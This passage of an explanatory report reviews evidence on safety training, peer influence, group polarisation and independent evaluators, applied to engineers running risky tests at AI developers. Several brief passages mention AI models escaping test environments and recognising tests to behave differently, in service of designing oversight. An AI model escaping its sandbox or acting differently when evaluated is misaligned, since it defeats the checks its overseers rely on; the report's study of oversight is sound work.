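Other field trials broadly agree with the San Diego result. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month experiment at another large company, offered half of the participants training after they clicked and found no improvement. In the half offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by the same team, warned that such training can leave employees confused or overconfident. It found a small benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues note that staff who only received an email warning of consequences for future failures did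 just as well, and take this to mean that the reminder matters more than the lesson. The warning also changed what staff stood to lose by clicking, which is closer to an organisational remedy than to teaching.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of continuous training. Successful phishing fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. But changes over time are hard to interpret because the failure rate depends heavily on which email is sent. In San Diego the least convincing email fooled under 2% of recipients and the most convincing fooled 31%, so a company could halve its failure rate by sending less convincing emails. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* acknowledges that random allocation and monthly modelling reduced this confounding but did not fully remove it.

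### Lectures and practice

If poor engagement is part of the problem, a more demanding course might do better. A 2006 review of workplace safety training by Burke and colleagues classed lectures, videos and pamphlets as least engaging, feedback and interactive computer courses as moderately engaging, and hands-on practice as most engaging. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* reports that the review found the most engaging methods about three times as effective as the least engaging. They had greater effects on knowledge and on accidents, illness and injuries, but results for what workers did on the job (safety performance) were mixed.

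Training that is three times as effective as a lecture may still have little effect. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* reports that Loosemore and Malouf studied compulsory safety courses for construction workers and found that the average score for attitudes to safety rose by only 3.78%. Yet lectures remain the most common method of safety training, according to *Tailoring Safety Training Material to Migrant Farmworkers*. They are cheap, and auditors accept a signed attendance sheet as evidence of training.

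For an AI developer, a practical exercise might give engineers a sandbox with a hidden route to the internet and ask them to find it before they start a test. Anna would probably remember that better than a slide. It would also let her practise the check, which matters if some of the benefit comes from confidence. Chloe would find the route at once, but she would still be short of time.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration came to a similar view of the limits of training in the 1990s. According to *Innovating Occupational Safety Training*, the agency recognised that training must be part of a broader system that includes commitment from the employer and control of the hazards themselves.

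### An ethics code for software developers

Many companies try to influence staff with a code of conduct, which costs less than a course and relies more on people's values than on their knowledge. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer.

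The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas that developers had posted online. In one, they had to decide whether to copy company data to a personal drive so that they could keep working at home.

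Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because groups of about 50 can reliably reveal only gaps of roughly 25 percentage points or more. In the situation about a responsibility to report, for example, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose the first of the two actions offered, against 33 of the 56 who did not (59%). The code may also have added little because the comparison group had just read that the company valued ethics, and 100 of the 105 professionals already believed that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for an organisation's success.

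One result suggests that teaching may be more promising when it uses real incidents, especially ones that ended badly for the people who went along with them. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to emit less pollution when regulators were testing them. Nineteen of the students recognised the case, and none of them said they would build software that evades a test. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to do so. However, nobody had assigned the 19 to learn about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

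McNamara and colleagues' experiment is closer to AI development than the hospital and construction studies are, because its participants write software, but it measured what they said they would do in an imaginary job. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. In a 2025 exchange about climate research, Dablander and colleagues argued that studies of interventions must measure behaviour. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, agreed that intentions and behaviour differ but defended changing intentions as a valid aim in itself. That defence is less useful to a company that wants fewer unsafe tests. If a course fails to change even intentions, the company has a reason to doubt it. If the course does change them, the company still hasn't tested the hardest step, which is turning intentions into behaviour.

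### Surgical teams

The best evidence for training comes from a programme in operating theatres that involved much more than teaching. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American military veterans, introduced it nationally from 2006. The VHA adapted it from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and to challenge one another when they see a danger.

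Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend a course together. Afterwards, staff had to hold a briefing before operations and a debriefing after them, using checklists they could adapt. Over the following year, the programme's staff coached each team in four telephone interviews.

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had joined the programme with 34 that had not yet joined, using data on 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The 7% fall was small enough to be chance. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills,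 2011) found that surgical complications also fell.

These outcomes are much more serious than quiz scores, but the comparison has weaknesses. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the untrained ones. Hospitals often improve after an unusually bad year, so some of the larger fall may have happened without the training. The VHA also didn't choose at random which hospitals went first, since regional directors ranked the available dates partly by how ready their hospitals were.

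The researchers tried to correct for this by matching hospitals with similar starting rates, size and complexity. After matching, the fall in deaths was about 50% greater with the programme than without it. They also found about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital had taken part, as one would expect if the programme worked. But they measured the change in untrained hospitals only from 2006 to 2007, while for 32 of the 74 trained hospitals they measured it from 2007 to 2008. If surgery improved everywhere in 2008, some of the improvement attributed to the programme had other causes.

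Even if the programme saved lives, it is hard to tell from the study which part did so, because every hospital in the programme got all the parts together. The day of lectures, videos and group exercises was training. The compulsory briefing changed how the group made decisions, and inviting everyone present to raise concerns changed who took part.

Neily and colleagues suspected that the briefings mattered most, because they gave the team a last chance to fix problems. In their data, each one-point increase in how widely a hospital used briefings and debriefings, on a four-point scale, was associated with 0.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. This is suggestive at most, because the hospitals themselves reported how many they held, and a well-run hospital may both brief more and lose fewer patients.

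Teams said they had discovered during briefings that one patient was taking blood thinners, that another needed clearance from a heart specialist, and, in other cases, that equipment or an implant was missing. In most cases, somebody in the room lacked information that a colleague had or could quickly find. The programme may have reduced deaths chiefly by preventing mistakes. It might also have made staff less willing to take chances knowingly, but the study did not measure that.

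At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a five-minute conversation before each dangerous test, in which someone has to say whether the environment has an internet connection and how they know. This would help Anna if anyone else on the call knew about the server. Chloe would have to tell her colleagues that the connection was open, which is harder than saying nothing, but they might let her go ahead if they all wanted to launch on Friday. The VHA tested the one-day course together with the briefings, so a company that buys only the course is not using the same programme.

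### When training is worth buying

Training makes most sense when people lack knowledge that would change what they do. At an AI developer, staff knowledge can quickly become outdated. Models gain new abilities, such as escaping a test environment, that staff who learned the job a year earlier have never had to guard against. A team may also adopt a new tool whose default settings nobody has examined.

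New recruits are another good case. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* found that newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attacks. If everyone received similar emails, each newcomer was at least three times as likely to be fooled as an established colleague.

It is worth checking what staff already know before paying to train them. A risk lead could ask 30 engineers, without warning, whether the standard setup can reach the internet. If 20 get it wrong, the company needs to tell them, though a label on the setup screen that reads "internet: on" might inform them faster than a course and would also reach people who joined the following week. If 28 get it right and audits keep finding open connections, a course would mostly tell people what they already know.

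When training is the right response, the evidence favours hands-on practice over slides. It also favours teaching people shortly before they need the skill, because gains in quiz scores can fade within months. Conner and Norman suggest that planning and self-monitoring may help people act on their intentions, so a course could end with each engineer writing down a specific plan, such as "If the closed setup will make me miss the date, I will ask for two more days before I start." This plan can only work if someone is willing to grant the extra days.

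### High scores and unchanged conduct

Companies usually judge a course by attendance, satisfaction and a test at the end. Results on all three can be excellent even when staff behave as they did before. To find out whether behaviour has changed, a company has to choose an action it can observe, such as checking that a test environment is isolated before using it, and record how often engineers do this both before and after the course.

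Suppose average quiz scores rise from 60% to 95%, while the share of tests with an open connection goes from 20% to 19%. The course has taught its material but has had little or no effect on the problem. If the share had dropped to 10%, the company would still need to check that the tests were comparable, because a month with no launches could produce the same fall. Comparing the results with those of similar engineers who have not yet taken the course would be fairer. The company should also measure again after three months or more, once the initial enthusiasm has worn off.

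If conduct hasn't changed, the quiz results can help explain why. The risk lead can check how the engineers who left connections open answered the question about the server. If most got it wrong, or have since forgotten the answer, a better course or a clearer screen might still work. If most got it right, they knew about the danger when they ran the test, and teaching them again is unlikely to help.

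## How peers and senior colleagues change risky choices

If an engineer knows about an open connection and still runs the test, the people with her may have influenced her decision. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence on risky choices in two main ways. Some have compared what individuals do alone with what they do in front of an audience, which resembles an engineer setting up a test while teammates look on. Others have asked groups to discuss a risky choice and compared the outcome with what the members thought beforehand, which is closer to a launch review.

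### The driving game

The US Army funded one of the most direct tests of whether changing who is present changes risk-taking, because it wanted to know how to put together fireteams, its four-person combat units. In *Adolescents in Peer Groups Make More Prudent Decisions When a Slightly Older Adult Is Present*, Silva, Chein and Steinberg (2016) studied men aged 18 to 22, most of them college students, who played a driving game. Each man played alone, while three men his own age watched, or while two men his own age and one man aged 25 to 30 watched.

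The game sends a car down a straight road with 32 intersections. At each one the light turns yellow as the car approaches, and the player decides whether to brake. Braking is safe but takes time. Driving on causes no delay if the way is clear, but a crash causes a longer delay than braking. The researchers measured risk-taking as the share of intersections at which the player didn't brake. Like Chloe, the engineer who ran her test on a connection she knew was open, the player knows that something may go wrong and has a safer option. However, the only harm in the game is a slower finish.

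The researchers told players they would get a $15 bonus if they beat a secret threshold, to make speed tempting. In fact, there was no threshold, and everyone got the money. They told players with an audience that each observer's bonus also depended on how the player did.

Twelve graduate students, aged 27 on average, took turns as the older man. Before the game, he and the others gave their names and years of study, so the others knew he was senior to them. The group then spent about ten minutes together before playing. He had instructions to behave neutrally and give no advice.

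| Comparison | Difference in share of lights run | 95% confidence interval | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three peers, against alone | 10 points more | 6 to 13 points more | 0.61 |
| Two peers and the older man, against alone | 1 point less | 7 points less to 6 more | 0.03 |
| Three peers, against two peers and the older man | 10 points more | 4 to 17 points more | 0.41 |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Ten points is about three extra lights out of 32. All the players had the same instructions about the danger of a crash and no further teaching about it, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain these results.

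### How much of this was the older man's doing

The comparison between playing alone and playing in front of three peers is sound because the researchers randomly sent four of the five volunteers in each session to the group room and the fifth to play alone. But they ran the sessions with the older man later, with new volunteers. Silva and colleagues report that the players in the two phases had similar backgrounds, but anything else that changed between the phases, such as the time of year or the kind of student who signed up, could have affected the result.

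The older man replaced one of three peers, and the smaller peer audience may explain part of his effect but is unlikely to explain all of it. In *Peer Influences on Adolescent Decision Making* (2013), Albert, Chein and Steinberg describe an earlier experiment with a version of the same game, in which two peers were enough to make 18- and 19-year-olds take more risks.

It is harder to tell why the older man made a difference. Besides being older, he was further on in his studies and deliberately unobtrusive, whereas the peers had no instructions to stay neutral and believed their own earnings depended on how the player did. A neutral 20-year-old stranger might have calmed the group just as well. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of age from that of seniority or demeanour. A company would need to know which one matters in order to choose the right person for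 the role. If it is seniority, the obvious choice is a manager, but a manager may want the launch more than anyone else present.

The shared bonus also makes the comparison with solo players harder to interpret. Solo players had only their own $15 at stake, while players with an audience thought they were also playing for the observers, which may explain some of the extra risk-taking in front of peers. But the bonus can't have been enough by itself to increase risk-taking, because players with the older man had the same arrangement and took no more risks than solo players on average.

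The older man appeared to bring risk-taking down to the solo level (*d* = 0.03), but the confidence interval extends to six points above that level, so more than half of the peer effect could have remained.

The researchers thought that the presence of peers makes young people keener on immediate rewards, and that an older person would weaken this effect. To test this, they asked players to choose between a sum of money today and $1,000 later, and worked out the sum today that each player valued as much as the later payment. The average was $588 for men who did the task alone, $534 with three peers and $566 with the older man present. The drop from $588 to $534 was statistically significant, but the $32 difference between the two kinds of group was not (*p* = 0.13, meaning that a gap at least this big would occur about one time in eight if the older man made no difference). Players who preferred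 quick money were also no more likely to run the lights.

*Group Influences on Young Adult Warfighters' Risk-Taking* (Steinberg, 2016), the project's final report to the Army, states that the older man significantly reduced both risk-taking and the preference for immediate rewards. The published figures support only the claim about risk-taking. The older man may well have made players more careful, but the experiment doesn't show how.

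### Tired players

The same project tested whether mental fatigue makes the influence of peers worse. Researchers had 56 men and 100 groups of four spend 20 minutes on a demanding task that required them to keep holding back a response. The 56 men then played alone, while in each group one man played and the others watched. The researchers compared the results with those of rested players from the earlier sessions.

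Fatigue made men who played alone take more risks (*d* = 0.40) but made almost no difference to those with peers (*d* = 0.07). Peers raised risk-taking whether or not the players were tired. Steinberg concluded that being with people their own age impairs young men's decisions about as much as mental fatigue does. The comparison again relies on sessions from different phases. The two fatigue effects also did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.10), so it is unclear whether fatigue matters less in company.

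If the same pattern held at an AI developer, a night's sleep before a dangerous test would reduce risk-taking more in an engineer working alone than in one surrounded by excited teammates. A driving game is weak evidence about how engineers behave, but the result suggests that rest doesn't remove the need to consider who else is present.

The project also found a reason not to separate peers completely. In a card game where players had to work out which decks paid off, players whose peers were watching learned faster from both gains and losses, and performed better. Steinberg wrote that replacing one peer with an older man did not slow this learning. The researchers also looked for personality traits that identified the men most susceptible to peers and found none, so an employer would struggle to solve the problem by hiring different people.

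### Adults in front of an audience

Most staff at an AI developer are older than the players in these experiments, and age seems to matter a great deal. Gardner and Steinberg's *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005) randomly assigned 306 people, in groups aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or over, to complete tasks alone or with two people their own age. Friends doubled risk-taking among the young teenagers. Later accounts say that friends had no effect on adults, but the paper's summary says only that peer effects were stronger in the two younger groups, which leaves open a smaller effect on adults.

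Albert and colleagues report the same pattern in a brain-imaging study. Participants played the driving game twice in a scanner, once alone and once knowing that two friends were watching on a nearby monitor. Adolescents took more risks when their friends were watching, but adults did not.

This makes it hard to apply the older-man result to a typical engineering team. In the driving game, the older man seemed to remove an increase in risk-taking that the peers had caused. If peers don't cause such an increase among 35-year-olds, a 45-year-old observer would have no increase to remove. The result applies best to interns and new graduates. For example, three 21-year-olds left to run tests over a weekend would be in a situation fairly close to the experiment.

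The effect is unreliable even among adolescents. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis of 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants, found an average effect of only 0.16, about a quarter of the 0.61 in the driving game. The results also varied widely, by more than chance would produce. If the true effects in different settings follow a bell curve with the spread the meta-analysis estimated, about 95% of them lie between −0.4 and 0.7, and more than a quarter are below zero, which means an audience would make adolescents more careful in those settings.

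Individual studies illustrate the range:

- Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making only Present in Males?*, tested 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 on a version of the driving game. Pupils with two classmates ran 33.9% of the lights and pupils playing alone ran 33.5% (*d* = 0.02). Boys took more risks than girls in company but not alone. However, neither the rise among boys nor the fall among girls was statistically significant when the researchers looked at each sex separately.
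- In *Explore with Me* (2022), Lorenz and Kray asked 184 young people aged 8 to 18 to inflate virtual balloons, which earned more money with each pump but could burst. Participants played once alone and once believing that a peer was watching by webcam. The audience made no overall difference to the number of pumps. It did lower a measure of risk-taking that the researchers derived from a mathematical model of the choices, which is weaker evidence of a reversal than fewer pumps would have been.
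- Chen, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences Across Adolescence*, studied 128 people aged 11 to 22 in pairs of friends. Being watched by the friend had no additional effect on risky choices that depended on age.

Defoe and colleagues found that pupils who ran more lights in the driving game also reported more risky behaviour in real traffic, but the correlation was only 0.14. Differences in the game therefore accounted for about 2% of the differences in the risky behaviour they reported.

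### What people think their audience wants

The 2022 meta-analysis found a significant effect only when the peers also expressed a taste for risk. In several other experiments, too, the audience's opinions mattered more than its presence. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025), which covered many kinds of behaviour besides risk-taking, found that adolescents were more likely to copy what they had seen peers do than to change their behaviour merely because peers were there. *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers* found that adolescents in a driving simulator crashed far more often when their passengers liked risk and told them what to do.

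Adults respond to opinions too. *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* describes a study in which 563 people, from late childhood to adulthood, rated how risky various everyday situations were, saw other people's ratings, and then rated the situations again. Every age group moved towards the ratings it had seen, although adults moved less. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, compared 40 adolescents with 28 adults aged 20 to 38 on a gambling task. For the riskiest gambles, adolescents took more risks than adults when peers were watching. But when the peers advised taking the gamble, adults followed the advice more than adolescents did. This finding is tentative because the study included only 28 adults, but it is a reason not to assume that adults are immune to peer influence.

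In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (2025), Seon and Chung asked 43 people, aged 21 on average, to choose between guaranteed payments and gambles. Participants first learned to predict the choices of two partners, one cautious and one bold. They then made their own choices, and the researchers told them that one partner or the other would later see some of these. Participants gambled less when the cautious partner would see the choice than when nobody would. They gambled somewhat more when the bold partner would see it, but this difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

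Seon and Chung explain the results with a simple formula:

P(gamble) = (1 − ω) × P(own) + ω × P(partner)

P(own) is how likely the person would be to gamble alone, and P(partner) is how likely they think the partner would be to gamble. The weight ω (omega) runs from 0, for someone who ignores the partner, to 1, for someone who does whatever they think the partner would do. Suppose an engineer would skip a check 60% of the time if nobody would know, and gives an observer's view a weight of 0.25. If she thinks the observer would skip it 20% of the time, her chance of skipping it falls to 50% (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20). If she thinks the observer would skip it 90% of the time, her chance rises to 67.5%.

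Before participants knew anything about their partners, they tended to predict that their partners would take more risks than they would themselves. This may partly explain why people so often take more risks when peers are watching. They may be trying to match a level of risk-taking that they wrongly expect of their peers.

The formula also suggests another explanation for the driving game. Players may have assumed that a 27-year-old graduate student would brake more often than they would, and moved towards what they thought he preferred. If so, his age mattered only because players used it to guess his preference. Senior people at an AI developer may have the opposite effect. An engineer who has seen her head of research accept three late checks without objection would expect him to accept a fourth, so his presence would make her bolder.

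### When adults decide together

In a launch review, people argue, hear what everyone else thinks and have to settle on an answer. Research on such discussions goes back to 1961, when James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students a set of dilemmas about imaginary people. In one, an engineer could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. For each dilemma, the students stated the lowest odds of success at which they would recommend the riskier option. They then discussed the dilemmas in groups and agreed on an answer to each. On average, the groups accepted lower odds than their members had beforehand.

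Psychologists called this the risky shift, and for a while it looked as if groups were more reckless than individuals. But some dilemmas reliably moved groups towards caution. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion also shifted attitudes unrelated to risk. They studied French secondary-school students, who mostly liked President de Gaulle and were mostly negative about Americans. After discussing both, the students thought even better of de Gaulle and even worse of Americans.

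Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect known as group polarisation. Unlike the audience effect, it doesn't depend on adolescence, and Stoner's participants were adults preparing to be managers. If most of a company's staff favour launching, the members of its launch review are therefore likely to be keener to launch after the discussion than before it. A committee of only cautious people should become more cautious, which could also do harm if it cancels tests that would have revealed a danger.

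Stoner's evidence is limited because his participants were advising fictional people, and nobody suffered if the advice was bad. Reviewers at an AI developer may know far more about the case, have more to lose, and have worked together for years. These differences could strengthen or weaken polarisation.

### Arguments and comparisons

There are two main explanations of why groups polarise. According to the theory of persuasive arguments, groups shift because their members hear new arguments, mostly for the side they already favour. For example, people who lean towards launching can mostly think of reasons to launch. Someone who enters the discussion with two reasons might leave with six, and be more convinced.

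According to social comparison theory, people adjust their positions to look good beside others. If a company admires decisiveness, each reviewer wants to be at least as decisive as her colleagues. A reviewer who thought she was bold learns in the meeting that she is only average, so she takes a bolder position to stand out again. Knowing her colleagues' positions is enough to cause this shift, even if she doesn't hear their reasons.

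Researchers have tried to separate the effect of knowing others' positions from the effect of hearing their reasons by showing people only one or the other. Daniel Isenberg reviewed this work in 1986 and concluded that both contribute, with persuasive arguments usually having the larger effect.

The difference between these two explanations matters when choosing a cautious member for a review group. If people change their choices mainly because of the arguments they hear, that member has to know something the others don't, such as how a similar test went wrong elsewhere. If they change mainly by comparing themselves with others, they have to see that member as someone worth comparing themselves with. A respected engineer with first-hand knowledge of an incident would meet both conditions, while a junior compliance officer reading from a checklist might meet neither.

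### A simplified example

Suppose five colleagues are deciding whether to launch with a new monitoring tool or wait for a slower one that they trust. Each privately writes down the lowest odds of the new tool working at which they would go ahead. Their answers are 3, 3, 5, 5 and 7 in 10. (In a real safety decision people might insist on 99 in 100, but small numbers make the sums easier.)

A lower number means more willingness to take a risk. The group's average here is 4.6, slightly on the risky side of 5. If 5 is neutral and discussion moves the average further from 5, on whichever side it starts, the group should become more willing to launch.

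If a sixth colleague who wants odds of at least 9 in 10 joins the group, the average rises to 5.3 (32 ÷ 6). This is on the cautious side, so discussion is now predicted to make the group more cautious instead of riskier. If discussion moves each group's average by half a point, the original five end up at 4.1 and the six at about 5.8. The sixth colleague therefore raises the average by only 0.7 before discussion, but the two groups differ by 1.7 afterwards.

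The newcomer has to be quite cautious for this to work. Someone at 7 would bring the average to exactly 5, and the model would predict no shift. A larger group is also harder to shift towards caution. If ten people had the same spread of views as the original five, one newcomer at 9 would only bring the average to neutral, and it would take two to move it to the cautious side.

A vote is harder to change than an average. Suppose everyone agrees that the tool has a 6 in 10 chance of working. Four of the original five would accept those odds, and four of the six still would after the newcomer joins, so a majority favours launching unless the discussion changes somebody's mind. At least one of the two people at 5 would have to move above 6 to produce a tie. A newcomer who can't persuade anyone can stop the launch only with formal authority.

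The model omits some features of real groups, which don't always move by the same amount, and one forceful speaker may influence a group more than an average can show. Its neutral point of 5 is also arbitrary. For decisions about dangerous AI models, the important question is whether most members would rather go ahead or wait. A group whose members all demand odds of at least 95 in 100 may still lean towards launching if they think the odds are 97 in 100.

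### Composing a review group

The following rules are inferences from these experiments, none of which tested a review group at an AI developer.

- Choose people for their views and knowledge rather than their age. Past decisions are a better guide than job titles. A risk lead can look up which reviewers have asked for a delay in the past two years, and whether they gave reasons that others found useful.
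- Find out which way the group leans before adding anyone. If the members already want to wait, another cautious voice will probably push them further than the evidence justifies.
- Keep the group small, or add more than one cautious member. A single dissenter among 11 people has little effect on the average and can easily be outvoted.
- Have the cautious member take part in the discussion itself. A written comment that arrives after the others have agreed can't supply arguments while they are still making up their minds.
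- Don't let interns and recent graduates run risky tests with only one another for company. Ask someone a few years older to be there, preferably someone they know to be careful. This is the rule closest to what Silva and colleagues tested, but even here the step from a driving game to a sandbox is a large one.
- Be wary of adding a senior person who is known to want the launch. Staff may adjust to what they think that person would do, even if he says nothing.

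These rules would have helped Chloe only if someone else had been involved in her decision. She chose the open connection by herself, and even a well-balanced launch review would have met too late to stop her. If the company had required her to agree on the setup with two colleagues, the result would have depended on who they were. Two teammates working to the same Friday deadline might have reassured her, while a colleague who had seen a model escape from a test might have persuaded her to wait.

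A company can check whether its reviews polarise by having members privately write down, before and after each discussion, the lowest odds of success at which they would go ahead. If discussion had no consistent effect, the average would move towards risk in about half of the reviews in which it changed. Movement towards risk in 15 or more out of 20 such reviews would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. A company that sees this pattern could change one or two members and repeat the exercise over the next 20 reviews. It should also compare the kinds of launch in the two periods, because easier decisions could make the new group look more cautious than it is.

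## Bringing in independent evaluators and people who can say no

If a company's launch reviews are becoming more tolerant of risk, it can add a safety officer to them or invite an outside evaluator. The safety officer knows the work and the people better but depends on the company for a salary and a career, while the evaluator has no bonus tied to the launch. Either way, the company has to decide when this person gets involved, what they can see, whether they can stop a launch, who pays them, and who receives their findings.

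### Choices about the role

Suppose Chloe's company takes on an evaluator, Farid, in the week she runs her test on a connection she knows is open. If he sees the test plan on Monday, she still has time to switch to the closed setup before Friday's launch. If he first hears of the test at the launch review, the company has already taken the risk and he can only object to the result. Involving him early has a drawback, because someone who helped shape the plan on Monday may be reluctant to criticise it on Friday. A company could avoid this by using different people for the test plan and the launch review.

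Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished version of an AI model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while its developer uses it internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alarms. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the point about procedures is hard to dispute, since no test of a finished model would reveal that Chloe had left a connection open.

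An evaluator's access can range from a summary written for them to the logs, messages and private conversations that a colleague could see. A summary protects trade secrets, but its writers choose what goes in. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued for interviews with employees because "they help you find your blind spots". However, staff who know that an outsider reads their messages may move awkward conversations elsewhere.

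An adviser can mention a vague doubt without stopping work, and leaves the decision with managers, who usually know more about the harm a delay would do. An evaluator with a veto can stop a test without persuading anyone. Suppose the company runs 100 tests a year, of which 10 are badly isolated, and Farid objects to eight of those 10 and to nine of the 90 good ones. With a veto, he stops eight bad tests and delays nine good ones. If he can only advise, and managers act on half his objections, he stops about four bad tests and delays four or five good ones. The veto is worth having if a bad test could do much more harm than a delay.

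An intermediate option is to let an objection pause a test for 48 hours, or to require a named executive to overrule it in writing, which takes little effort and leaves a record for any later investigation. A much stronger option is the treaty that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, with authority to pause development.

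Developers have most of the money and can afford as many evaluators as they need, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that relies on donations avoids this problem but has to find donors. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to assign evaluators. Evaluators' future fees would then not depend on favourable verdicts, provided that no developer controlled the body.

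Finally, Farid needs someone to report to. Chloe's manager could close the connection within the hour, but may have caused the hurry. The board has power over the manager but meets less often. Publishing findings puts outside pressure on the company, though it will be warier of showing things to someone who publishes. Farid could combine these routes by sending same-day warnings to whoever can fix a fault and regular reports to the board and the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for taking urgent findings to someone more senior.

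### Random inspections in California

Some of the best evidence on outside checks comes from dangerous workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in hazardous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and, as closely as possible, size.

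Inspections reduced injuries by an estimated 9.4% a year and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. Injuries stayed lower for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

Choosing workplaces for inspection at random keeps researchers from crediting inspections with improvements that would have happened anyway. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often visit after a serious accident, and that injury rates usually fall after a spike anyway. The same mistake would be easy to make with OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed serious incidents a few weeks before promising to take in evaluators. If they have fewer incidents in 2027, some of the improvement might have happened without any evaluators.

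Levine and his colleagues used insurance claims rather than firms' injury logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so the logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the work has become safer. Similarly, an evaluator who uncovers unlogged incidents at an AI developer would make incidents seem more common than before.

Levine reported no detectable harm from inspections to firms' survival, employment or sales, which is relevant to a company that might fear outside checks will slow it down. The 95% confidence interval for employment ran from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, which makes a large loss of jobs unlikely. For sales it ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study could have missed a substantial fall in sales. The average firm's injury claims cost $25,253 a year, and a 26% cut saves about $33,000 over five years. Executives in an insurer's survey put indirect costs,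 such as lost production, at $2 to $5 for every dollar of claims. Including these brings the saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection.

The study measured injuries, not the choices that led to them. Levine suggested that firms may have complied better because they fixed the faults inspectors had found, because inspectors gave them information, or because a visit made them more aware of safety. Giving information is close to training and might have helped people like Anna, who didn't know about the open connection. So the result supports outside checks, but it doesn't show that people knowingly took risks less often.

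Cal/OSHA's inspectors also had legal authority, which an invited evaluator lacks. They visited single-site firms with an average of 34 employees, where many of the hazards were probably familiar ones, such as missing machine guards, which are easier to spot than a hidden route to the internet.

### Risk officers, resident inspectors and NASA

Banks offer some evidence about how much standing an internal safety officer needs. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at large American banking groups. The score included whether the chief risk officer was an executive and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and less exposure to rare but very large losses.

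These risk officers were not assigned at random, and a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and lend carefully, so the officer may not have caused the better results. The study does suggest an easy check for a board member, who can find out whether the head of safety has the same rank and pay as the people whose launches they are supposed to question.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They spend their working days at the plant, but the NRC employs them and limits how long they stay at one site. Every commercial plant has them, so there is no comparison group to show how much they help.

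Independent evaluators who can say no are not a guarantee, because they can still give way to commercial pressure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had people on site and the legal power to shut the plant. It had wanted the plant inspected by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision.

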